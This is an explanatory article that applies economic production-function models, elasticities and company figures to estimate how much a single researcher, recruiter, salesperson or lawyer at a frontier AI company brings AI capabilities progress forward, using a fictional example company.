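# How much a single worker changes the pace of AI capabilities, and how to estimate it

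## What one worker's contribution to AI progress means

One worker's contribution to artificial intelligence (AI) progress is the effect of that person's work on how soon AI systems reach a given level of ability. The worker could be someone who makes the models, or a recruiter, salesperson, lawyer, accountant or office manager at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Economists have long studied what one more worker adds to a factory, and their tools can be used for AI developers too. Nobody has measured the contribution directly, so estimates have to combine company records, studies of hiring and departures in other industries, and mathematical models of how research turns into better AI.

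How much one worker speeds up AI progress matters to people weighing a job offer from an AI company. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), argues that the overwhelming majority of jobs at the leading developers probably speed progress up, either directly through research and engineering or indirectly by promoting products, attracting investors or otherwise helping the company succeed. This claim is about the direction of the effect and not its size, so it would hold whether a recruiter sped progress up by a second or by a week.

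Capabilities progress here means improvement in what the best AI systems can do. A non-research worker is an employee of an AI developer whose job is neither research nor engineering models.

### Algorithms, computing power and data

Capabilities progress has three inputs: better algorithms, more computing power and more data.

Algorithms are the methods engineers use to build and train a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability, so a method that halves the computing power doubles the efficiency. One measure is the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026,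 so efficiency doubled about every nine months. Researchers and engineers do this work, and the non-research staff closest to it are the recruiters who find them.

AI developers use computing power for the long training runs that produce models, for experiments that show which ideas to include in the next run, and for running finished models, either for customers or as AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside the company. Many departments help obtain it. Finance staff raise money, salespeople bring in revenue, and lawyers and procurement staff negotiate the contracts. Anthropic, for example, plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to the Wall Street Journal's account of its share-offering documents, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

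Data includes the text, code and human judgements that a model trains on. Research teams choose and clean it, but lawyers negotiate the licences, operations staff manage the contractors who write and grade examples, and product teams run the services that generate more data as people use them. Researchers disagree about how scarce data is. Cunningham and colleagues cite some who think a lack of good data could hold capabilities back, and others who find that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data.

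The inputs also affect one another. Revenue from current models pays for later computing and data, which is the main reason to think that a salesperson affects capabilities at all. AI systems now do part of the research too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published about its own workforce, found that by August 2026 employees' AI agents were working six hours for every hour their users worked.

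Any input can become a bottleneck, so scarce that adding more of the others hardly speeds up the work. If experiments are already queueing for machines, another researcher mostly lengthens the queue. Economists call the relationship between inputs and output a production function, and its shape determines how much an extra person adds to output.

### How many people work at these companies

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of staff over a year, according to the company's workforce study, reported in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Technical hiring still grew, but sales, finance and recruitment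 grew faster. If the 56% share held at the end of September, Anthropic had roughly 3,000 technical employees and 2,300 others.

Anthropic's "technical" category is probably wider than "research", because it includes software engineers as well as machine-learning staff, and some of those engineers presumably build products or internal tools. Non-technical employees are also coding more. They went from two coding sessions with AI agents a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026, and one sales representative built a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours. A count of job titles therefore gives only a rough idea of who does what.

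The figures for OpenAI give total headcount but no comparable split. The company had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*, which relays a Financial Times report. Most of the new hires were to go into product development, engineering, research and sales. Vedomosti's *OpenAI планирует почти удвоить штат сотрудников до конца года* (2026), based on the same report, put the pace at about 12 hires a day. The four hiring categories include both people who train models and people who sell them, so the research share could have risen or fallen.

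### Time brought forward

AI capability has no natural unit. Researchers use test scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles, but a fraction of a point on an index is hard to interpret. A worker's contribution is easier to understand as time, meaning how much sooner a given level of capability arrives because of their work. If their work causes a model that would have appeared on 10 June to appear on 9 June, they have brought it forward by a day.

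A worker can move AI progress forward once or change its speed, and the two have different effects over time. If an engineer finds a trick that saves 1% of the computing needed for training, she moves her company forward by about four days of algorithmic progress on the GPT-2 yardstick, where efficiency grows about two and a half times a year. Overall capabilities would advance by less, since computing and data are growing as well. If she does nothing else for five years, her contribution is still four days of algorithmic progress.

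If a recruiter's work makes his company run 0.01% faster for as long as he stays, the company is 0.01% of a year ahead after one year, or about 53 minutes, and nearly four and a half hours ahead after five years. When he leaves, the lead stops growing, but the company keeps it. In general, a fractional speed gain *s* that lasts for a time *T* brings progress forward by *s* × *T*, so the claim that somebody "speeds up AI by 0.01%" is incomplete unless it includes how long the speedup lasts.

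Measuring contributions in time has another advantage. If staff and computing stay fixed and the pace of progress depends only on how far the company has already come, a step forward puts the company further along the same path. Every later milestone then arrives earlier by the same amount of time, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. This is useful because nobody knows which is happening. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% and think it has been rising.

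As a company's staff and computing grow, the time saved by an earlier contribution shrinks. Suppose that colleagues would eventually have had to find the engineer's trick themselves. She saved them a fixed amount of effort, equal to four days of work at the company's present strength. If the company's research effort doubles every year, the same work would take two days a year later and one day the year after that. Anthropic's headcount has more than doubled twice in 21 months, so the effect is not small. The sensible convention, used for the figures that follow, is to measure the time saved at the pace of the year in which the person did the work.

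### An example company

The calculations from here on use a fictional company with simple numbers. Of its 5,000 employees, 2,000 are researchers and engineers who work on models and 3,000 are non-research workers. It spends $10 billion a year on research computing (training and experiments) and pays separately for the machines that serve its customers.

The example's numbers are invented but plausible. The headcount lies between OpenAI's in March 2026 and Anthropic's in September. The research share, 40%, is lower than Anthropic's 56% because it leaves out engineers who do not work on models. Anthropic reported $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026, covering both customers and research, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. At that rate, the full-year total would be about $18 billion, so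 the example company's spending on research computing is a little over half of that.

### Total, average and marginal

In a year the example company makes a year's worth of progress, by definition. Without its staff it would make none. So the total contribution of the whole workforce to the company's own progress is one year, or 8,760 hours, and dividing by 5,000 gives an average of one hour and 45 minutes per employee. (How far one company's progress moves the whole field is a separate matter.)

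The decision to take or leave a job depends on the worker's marginal contribution, which is what changes when the company has one person more or fewer and everybody else stays in place. The hour and three quarters calculated above doesn't measure this, so it would be wrong to conclude that hiring a person brings AI forward by that much.

An extra researcher adds less than the average researcher's share of progress because the newcomer brings no additional computing. The company's 2,000 researchers share $10 billion of machines, or $5 million each. Hiring one more reduces everyone's share by about $2,500. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% more researchers with the same computing would speed the company up by 0.3%. Then 20 extra researchers would bring progress forward by about 26 hours a year, or 1.3 hours each. Dividing the year's 8,760 hours by 2,000 researchers gives an average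 of 4.4 hours, which would overstate the newcomer's effect more than threefold.

The average is especially misleading for non-research workers. If the company lost all 2,000 researchers, its progress would stop. It would also soon stop without the other 3,000 workers, because nobody would pay salaries, sign contracts or bring in money. Each group could therefore be credited with the whole year's progress, which would count that year twice. An average based on either group's credit has this problem, and it can't be used to estimate how much the 41st accountant adds to progress.

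The average can also be too low. If a data-centre contract is waiting for the only lawyer who understands electricity regulation, a second such lawyer might speed up AI progress by days.

Revenue per employee can be an accurate average and still be no guide to what the next hire will bring in. Anthropic took in over $6.6 million per employee in the twelve months to September 2026, by thezvi's calculation, from $35 billion of revenue and about 5,300 staff. The comparable figures are $3.2 million at Meta and $2.5 million at Google, according to Business Insider calculations that appear in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 86-fold while its headcount rose a little more than fivefold, according to figures from its amended filing that Rai reports in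 *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Revenue per employee therefore rose some fifteenfold, which doesn't mean that each employee became fifteen times as important to the company. Better models, more computing and a surge in demand presumably account for most of the increase, and Anthropic itself credits part of it to staff using its AI system, Claude.

### Gross and net

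A worker's marginal contribution depends on the baseline. The gross contribution is how much sooner AI progress happens than if the job were left undone. The net contribution is how much sooner it happens than if this person had not taken the job, in which case the company would usually have hired someone else.

Suppose a recruiter at the example company brings progress forward by 30 minutes a year compared with leaving the job unfilled, and the runner-up would have brought it forward by 27. The recruiter's net contribution is three minutes a year. If hiring the runner-up would have taken an extra month, the runner-up would have contributed only about 25 minutes in the first year, so the recruiter's net contribution that year would be about five minutes. The net contribution can be negative if the runner-up would have been the better recruiter.

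Without a given worker, colleagues or software may do the work instead of a new hire. The net figure should account for this because it is part of what would really have happened. At Anthropic, for example, AI assistants increasingly handle scheduling, email and purchase reviews, and administrative departments have grown little while the company has expanded.

People disagree about how much weight to give the replacement. 80,000 Hours reject the argument that taking a job at an AI company makes no difference because somebody else would have done it. They argue that an offer is some evidence that the company expects better work from this person than from the next in line, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest talent is scarce. These are good reasons to think that the net contribution is above zero, but they do not show that it is large, since the person hired may be only slightly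 better than the runner-up. 80,000 Hours add that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. But leaving it out of the calculation sets the net contribution equal to the gross one, which for the recruiter above gives 30 minutes instead of the correct three.

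## How much one more researcher adds

Researchers are the benchmark for estimating how much everyone else at an AI company contributes. A recruiter, for example, affects capabilities largely by finding researchers, so estimating the recruiter's effect requires an estimate for those researchers. The figures that follow are gross contributions.

### A formula for research

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a simple production function in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post about Anthropic's claims for its Mythos model. He estimates the pace at which algorithms improve as

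pace of algorithmic progress = (labour speed)^0.55 × (experiment computing)^0.45

Both inputs are measured relative to today, so the current staff and machines give a pace of 1. Labour speed is how fast everybody at the company works. If they all worked twice as fast on the same machines, algorithms would improve 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubled its experiment computing, the pace would double, because the exponents add up to 1.

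Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in output caused by a 1% change in one input while the others stay fixed. Here, staff who work 1% faster improve algorithms 0.55% faster. Economists call a formula with constant exponents like these Cobb–Douglas. It assumes that doubling labour speed multiplies the pace by 1.46, however few machines there are. Greenblatt trusts it only for changes of less than about thirtyfold, and a change of one person in 2,000 is well within that range.

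He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the other third to bigger training runs. Faster staff speed up only the algorithmic part, so if everyone worked four times as fast, algorithms would improve 2.15 times as fast and AI overall 1.75 times as fast (two thirds of 2.15, plus one third). To double the overall pace, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement, not measurement. He also finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for computing somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse. The fourfold speedup would make overall progress 2.1 times as fast with the first pair and 1.3 times as fast with the second, instead of 1.75.

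### Faster people and more people

Hiring doesn't make anyone work faster, so headcount can't go directly into the formula. Greenblatt distinguishes a company whose staff all work *X* times as fast from one with *X* times as many staff of the same quality, and considers the second much less useful.

A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make the same goods twice, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work produces almost nothing of value, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra people also take up their colleagues' time. One AI researcher interviewed by Forethought, a research organisation, worried that extra workers would all end up reviewing each other's code, and that a project can slow down as engineers join it. Faster researchers avoid most of these problems.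 Someone who works at double speed reaches the second step of a project sooner, while a new colleague may have to wait for the first step to finish.

The parallelisation penalty expresses the loss as an exponent below 1 on headcount. With an exponent of 0.6, doubling the number of researchers has the same effect as making the existing ones 2^0.6 = 1.52 times as fast. In Greenblatt's formula, this doubling raises the overall pace of progress by 17%, compared with 31% for making everyone twice as fast.

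The right exponent, where 1 means no penalty, is uncertain and probably falls as a company grows. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, make assumptions equivalent to an exponent of about 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000. The example company has 2,000 researchers, so 0.6 is a reasonable central value, with 0.4 as a pessimistic case.

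### One researcher-year at the example company

Suppose the example company hires 20 more researchers, which is 1% of its 2,000, and keeps its computing the same. With a penalty exponent of 0.6, this is like making everyone 0.6% faster. Algorithms then improve 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33% faster, and overall progress speeds up by two thirds of that, or 0.22%. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the company gains about 19 hours, so each new hire brings its progress forward by about 58 minutes.

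In general, a researcher who works for a year brings the company's progress forward by

8,760 hours × ⅔ × labour exponent × penalty exponent ÷ number of researchers

This is the researcher-hour benchmark, and the table shows how it varies with the two exponents.

| Penalty exponent | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 21 minutes | 39 minutes | 49 minutes |
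| 0.6 | 32 minutes | 58 minutes | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| 1 | 53 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes | 2 hours 3 minutes |

The number of researchers matters as much as either exponent. At a company with 4,000 researchers, the central estimate would be 29 minutes.

The benchmark applies to a new researcher who is as good as the company's average researcher. Greenblatt and Lifland think the quality of the best researchers matters more than that of the median one, so a few hires would add many times the benchmark and a typical hire would add less. The benchmark also leaves out the months a new researcher spends learning how the company works.

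Spending gives a rough check on the benchmark. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company buys its inputs in the cheapest combination, each input's share of spending matches its elasticity. Otherwise the company could speed up by moving a dollar from one input to another. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If the other two thirds goes to computing, then 1% more researchers should improve algorithms half as much as 1% more computing. Greenblatt's exponent for computing is 0.45, so the exponent for headcount would be about 0.22 instead of 0.33. One researcher-year would then be worth 39 minutes, almost exactly the result for a penalty exponent of 0.4.

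This check assumes that companies correctly judge the value of what they buy and can buy as much of it as they want. Greenblatt and Lifland note that AI companies effectively can't pay more to get faster or much better employees. If companies want to hire more good researchers than they can find, the next one is worth more than the spending share implies.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct approach: asking research managers how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Under Greenblatt's formula and a penalty exponent of 0.6, algorithmic progress would be 26%, 37% and 72% faster, respectively. Answers far from these would show which exponent to change.

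### What if computing is the bottleneck?

The formula would overstate a researcher's value if experiments, rather than people, limited the company's progress. Whether they do depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing. At 1, the production function is Cobb–Douglas. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and staff can make up for missing machines by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. Below 1, they are complements. At zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, so a researcher without machines to test ideas on adds nothing.

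Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, computing and chip rental prices, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became far cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, labour and computing are substitutes, and if they barely changed the mix, the two are complements. Whitfill and Wu compared each company with itself over time and estimated the elasticity at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

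They then changed only how they measured computing. Some ideas work at a small scale and fail at a large one, so a realistic experiment needs more computing as models grow. The second version therefore measured computing by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. The elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the fixed-recipe case.

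The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell relative to wages, and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because the experiments kept getting bigger. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. With the first price, this suggests that they substituted computing for labor as it got cheaper, while with the second it suggests that they couldn't do without computing even as it got more expensive.

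Neither number is very reliable. The headcounts include operations and product staff. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed, which is a bigger problem for the second version. The ratio may also be wrong, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and experiments took the rest. A wrong but constant ratio wouldn't matter, but one that changed over time could distort both results. The first version has better data, but if it were right, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. Instead, the answer changed completely. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings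 inconclusive.

The disagreement over the elasticity of substitution matters less for one researcher than for a company that doubles its staff. Suppose labour's exponent is 0.55 today. If the company doubled its effective labour and kept the same machines, an elasticity of 2.58 would raise the exponent to 0.65, and one of 0.5 would lower it to 0.38. Adding one person to 2,000 hardly changes the exponent under either elasticity, so the estimate depends on the exponent at the present mix of labour and machines. The exception is when research needs labour and machines in fixed proportions. Then, if every experiment slot already has a researcher waiting for it, the next hire adds nothing until more machines arrive. AI companies keep hiring researchers at high pay, so they presumably don't believe they are in that position.

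### Asking researchers, and imagining a slower company

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, while computing for training and experiments kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most of them named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint.

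Greenblatt's formula, with a penalty exponent of 0.6, gives a speedup of about 14 for this scenario, though 900-fold is far outside the range in which he trusts it. Four of the five interviewees gave a lower answer, roughly threefold, for at least one of the periods they considered. The fifth thought that 60 years of progress would take three, a twentyfold speedup. A threefold speedup corresponds to a labour exponent of about 0.25, which would make a researcher-year at the example company worth 27 minutes. A twentyfold speedup corresponds to 0.62, or 65 minutes. If computing becomes a tighter constraint as labour grows, the first researchers added speed up progress more than later ones, so both figures probably understate what one more researcher adds now.

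Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that automating AI research would initially speed up software progress by between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. The estimate draws on surveys of researchers and a Cobb–Douglas model, so it isn't independent of the evidence above.

The interviewees also disagreed about where extra labour would help. One said that experiments were already waiting for machines. Others pointed out that small experiments take longer to code than to run, and one said that fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks) is short of talent more than computing. Their estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs in experiments ranged from 5% to a factor of five. An extra person on a fine-tuning team could therefore add much more than the average suggests, while an extra person waiting for machines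 to run large training experiments could add much less.

Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much progress a company would lose if it had less labour. They imagine a normal company with 4,000 staff and a year to work, and a slow company with only a week and 800 staff, none of them better than the normal company's median researcher. Both have the same total computing. Greenblatt guesses that the slow company would make at most about a tenth of the normal company's algorithmic progress. He then imagines an automated company with 200,000 staff, all of world-class quality, and 50 years of working time for each calendar year. He argues that if the slow company makes a tenth of the normal company's progress, the automated company should make at least ten times as much as the normal one, and his best guess is 20 times.

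A labour exponent of 0.25 looks too low when applied to the slow company. With that exponent and Greenblatt and Lifland's penalty of 0.7, the company would make 28% of a normal year's progress in one week with a fifth of the staff. With an exponent of 0.55, it would make about 6%. Anyone who finds 28% absurd has reason to use a higher exponent than 0.25.

But labour might matter more when it is cut than when it is added. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of wheat, which grows far less with 100 times less water but hardly any more with 100 times more. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing used in the field has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without labour or computing ever making the other useless. Another problem with the comparison is that a company suddenly cut to a week would be using methods designed for a year, while one that had always worked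 in weeks would have built faster training runs and automated more of its testing. The real loss from less labour is therefore probably smaller than the thought experiment suggests.

Adding one researcher is a tiny increase from the present, which lies between the cut and the expansion. The interviews about the expansion suggest exponents mostly around 0.25, and Greenblatt's guess about the cut suggests about 0.5. His 0.55 is therefore towards the top of the range, and the 58 minutes may be somewhat high.

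### When AI agents do research too

The AI agents that now do part of the research can make an extra human either more or less valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, provides a way to tell which. The model divides research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them and only people can do the rest. There are *L* human researchers, and the company's AI agents supply as much work as *X* researchers on the tasks they can do. Total research capacity *R* is

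R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as α is below X/(L+X), and simply L + X above that point. Here σ measures how well progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. Tadepalli's baseline is 0.61, below 1, so neglected tasks hold back the others.

Below the threshold, the elasticity of research capacity to human headcount is the second term's share of the whole bracket. The conversion to minutes assumes that the example company's agents supply the work of 20,000 researchers, ten times its human staff, and uses Tadepalli's capacity in place of headcount in the benchmark. The last column shows time at the company's pace under these assumptions, and that pace is faster in the lower rows.

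| Share of tasks AI can do | Research capacity (in researchers) | Capacity added by one more human (in researchers) | Time brought forward by one human researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1 | 58 minutes |
| 30% | 4,600 | 2.2 | 55 minutes |
| 50% | 8,600 | 3.5 | 47 minutes |
| 80% | 19,800 | 3.1 | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 22,000 | 1 | 5 minutes |

When AI can do half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, which now limits the company. An extra human adds as much capacity as 3.5 researchers did before. But the company's capacity is also more than four times as large, so that person contributes a smaller share of its progress and saves it less time. When AI can do more than 91% of the tasks, the agents are spread so thinly that the company does better by putting people back on work that AI could do, and an extra human is then one more worker among 22,000.

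Two kinds of AI improvement therefore have opposite effects on how much time one more researcher saves. If agents become cheaper or more numerous but can do no new tasks, the tasks left to humans become a tighter bottleneck and one more researcher saves more time. With half the tasks automated, a researcher-year saves 35 minutes if the agents supply the work of 4,000 researchers, and 47 minutes if they supply the work of 20,000. If agents learn to do new tasks and their total work stays the same, one more researcher saves less time.

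Tadepalli's estimates suggest that the second effect is stronger. Each time total research effort to date doubles, the work agents can do on a given stock of machines doubles about 1.07 times, while the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research doubles about 3.45 times. When the ceiling rises faster than the agents' work, the time saved by an extra human eventually falls towards what any other worker saves. The ceiling rose faster in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, but the inputs are noisy and Tadepalli warns against reading such shares as probabilities.

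Nobody outside the companies can place a real one in the table. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only the totals. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement in which OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests the amount of AI work increased rapidly, but it doesn't show how many new tasks the agents had learned.

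Tadepalli acknowledges that the model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments. Agents that write code and propose ideas add to the queue for experiments, and running the agents uses machines that could have run experiments. If that queue limits a company's progress, an extra researcher would save less time than the table shows, unless that person is unusually good at deciding which experiments to skip.

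## How non-research work reaches capabilities

A recruiter or an accountant affects capabilities indirectly, through researchers' time, the number of researchers, computing power or data. We estimate a worker's gross contribution by following each of these routes step by step, from cause to effect.

### The rule for chains

Cunningham and colleagues give the rule in their model of AI systems that help to improve AI. To find how strongly one quantity affects another through several steps, they multiply the elasticities of the steps. If more than one path connects the two quantities, they do this for each path and add up the results:

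total effect = sum over all paths of (elasticity of link 1 × elasticity of link 2 × …)

This is the chain rule from calculus, which holds for any small change, including one employee's. In Redwood Research's formula, for example, multiplying labour's exponent of 0.55 by the two-thirds share of algorithms gives an overall elasticity of about 0.37.

Most links have elasticities below 1, so long chains tend to have weak effects. A chain of three links with elasticities of 0.5 passes on only an eighth of the original percentage change. If any link has an elasticity of zero, the chain has no effect, so it helps to check each route for links that could be zero.

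Greenblatt works through one such chain for AI tools in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). He guesses that by April 2026 the tools helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times as fast would have, but made AI progress overall only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. On these figures, engineers who work 1% faster speed up AI progress by 0.3% to 0.4%. This is close to the 0.37 above, though both figures rest on the same person's judgement.

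### Saving researchers' time

IT technicians, office managers, executive assistants and the finance staff who process expenses do work that researchers would otherwise do themselves or be slowed down without.

Suppose a support worker at the example company saves 100 researchers 0.5% of their time, which is ten hours a year each, or about 12 minutes a week. The company has 2,000 researchers, so research staff as a whole become 0.025% faster. Multiplying by 0.37 gives a speedup of 0.0092%, which brings progress forward by about 48 minutes over a year of 8,760 hours.

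The saved time adds up to half a researcher-year. It brings progress forward by more than half a year of a new researcher's work, which would add only 29 minutes, because the parallelisation penalty applies to extra people but not to saved time.

A support worker who takes over researchers' chores, and does them exactly as fast as the researchers would, saves them at most 2,000 hours in a working year of 2,000 hours, which is worth 96 minutes. The 0.5% estimate assumes half of that, or 1,000 hours and 48 minutes. Someone who fixes shared problems can exceed the 2,000-hour limit, since an IT engineer saves that many researcher-hours by preventing a single hour-long outage across the company. But 48 minutes can hardly be typical. If all 3,000 non-research workers saved researchers 1,000 hours each, they would save 3 million hours a year, and the researchers work only about 4 million.

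Managers also affect researchers' time, and economists have measured the difference between good and bad managers in other industries. A manager who adds a weekly half-hour meeting for 100 researchers takes about 2,500 hours of their time a year, more than twice what the support worker saves.

Saving researchers time does little for capabilities if they don't use that time for research, or if they use it for the least valuable item on their list. Greenblatt sees a similar effect with AI tools, which lead people to take on lower-value tasks that the tools happen to be good at. For the same reason, asking researchers how much time support staff save them would give too high an estimate of the staff's effect. Greenblatt thinks engineers would need perhaps 3 to 20 times as long to do their present work without AI tools, but would accept working 1.6 times as fast in exchange for giving up the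 tools. Researchers without an assistant would presumably skip some of the travel bookings and reports that the assistant now handles.

The chain also breaks if researchers spend their days waiting for machines. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, models algorithmic progress as if experiment computing were its only input. They assume this mainly because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, so it isn't evidence that labour makes no difference. If it were true, though, the support worker's 48 minutes and a recruiter's contribution would both be zero.

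### Hiring researchers sooner

If a recruiter gets six researchers to join one month earlier than they otherwise would have, the company gains six researcher-months, or half a researcher-year. At 58 minutes per researcher-year, this brings progress forward by about 29 minutes.

The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the recruiter fills each post a month sooner. If the six posts would otherwise have stayed empty all year, the company would gain six researcher-years, which would speed up capabilities by nearly six hours. A company that hundreds of good researchers apply to would fill its posts quickly without any particular recruiter, so even a month may be too high. For a rare specialist whom several companies are trying to hire, a month may be too low.

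A recruiter may also find better people. If the six hires are each 10% more productive than the people the company would otherwise have found, and they stay for four years, the company gains another 2.4 researcher-years, or about 2 hours 20 minutes of capabilities progress. This is nearly five times the gain from hiring sooner. The 10% is invented, but the comparison suggests that judging candidates well can matter more than hiring quickly, and that a recruiter who fills posts quickly with weaker people can set the company back.

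Recruiting also uses researchers' time, because they interview the candidates. A recruiter who screens applicants well enough to spare researchers 200 hours of interviews saves a tenth of a researcher-year, worth about ten minutes. This saving is a separate path in the chain rule, so we add its ten minutes to the 29.

Hiring researchers sooner doesn't speed up research if the company has no room for more of them. A team with a fixed number of posts, or a fixed allowance of machines, just reaches its limit sooner. A researcher hired a month early also adds little at first if new hires need a lot of help from colleagues, but the company gets that month back later because the newcomer finishes learning the job a month sooner.

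### Money that buys computing

Suppose a salesperson at the example company makes $10 million of sales a year that the company would not otherwise have made, and the company spends a fifth of this, $2 million, on research computing. It already spends $10 billion, so its research computing grows by 0.02%. If it splits the extra machines between training and experiments in the usual proportion, experiment computing also grows by 0.02%. Multiplying by 0.45 for computing and by algorithms' two-thirds share gives an overall speedup of 0.006%. Counting only the effect through experiments, the salesperson brings progress forward by about 32 minutes a year.

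Experiments produce methods that the company keeps, so each year of extra experiments adds to a lasting lead. A bigger training run improves one model, but the size of the next run depends on the machines the company has by then. If its runs are always 0.02% larger than they would have been, its models are always ahead of where they would have been by the same small amount. Economists call this a change in level rather than a change in the rate of growth.

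Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If growth of 4.5 times a year produces a third of each year's progress, then 0.02% more training computing gives a one-time gain of about 23 minutes. Their own calibration assumes that training computing and algorithmic efficiency count equally and that efficiency triples every year. Training computing then accounts for nearly 60% of progress, and the gain rises to about 40 minutes. After five years at constant size, the company would be more than two and a half hours ahead through experiments, but still only 23 to 40 minutes ahead through training.

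Either figure could be too low if new methods work best in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of the biggest models. If methods do work better at scale, a bigger run also makes the company's existing methods more valuable.

These numbers are small compared with the differences between models. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, 0.02% more training compute raises a model's score on the Epoch index by 0.0013 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would need about 17% more training compute to produce that gap through compute alone.

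One way the money route can fail is that extra revenue may not raise spending by the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues observe that AI companies finance most of their spending from outside investment, and that investors' expectations affect their budgets more than current revenue does. If investors would have made up 80% of the missing $2 million, the sale adds only $400,000 of computing, and the 32 minutes become about six. An investor-relations manager who closes a funding round a month early adds nothing if the company still has money left from the last one.

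But investors also look at revenue when they decide how much to invest. If they value the company at 20 times its annual revenue, $10 million of new recurring sales adds $200 million to its value. A company that sells 5% of itself that year then raises $10 million more for the same stake. If a fifth of that also goes into research computing, the salesperson's effect doubles. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on how investors respond to revenue and to better models. Cunningham and colleagues list credible estimates of financing costs among the data they would like companies to publish.

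Sales can even slow research down. The example company pays separately for the machines that serve new customers, but if it can't buy any more, those machines must come from research. Suppose the $10 million of sales takes $4 million of computing away from research. The company then loses about an hour of progress a year from having less computing for experiments, and its training runs shrink as well. In that case, the salesperson helps only if the revenue later buys more machines than the new customers use now.

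### Chips, power and permits

An AI company can't always get computing power when it wants it, even if it has the money. It needs chips, a building for them, electricity, and permission from local authorities to build and connect to the grid. Procurement staff, energy specialists, lawyers and policy staff work on getting these.

Their effect can be large, because a single contract or permit covers so many machines. If a lawyer gets a data centre open a week sooner, and the site holds 5% of the example company's research machines, the company gains a week's use of those machines, or 0.096% of a year's research computing. Through experiments alone, that brings progress forward by about two and a half hours, roughly five times what the salesperson adds in a year. Lawyers rarely get a permit on their own, so the figure is the combined effect of everyone who worked on the site.

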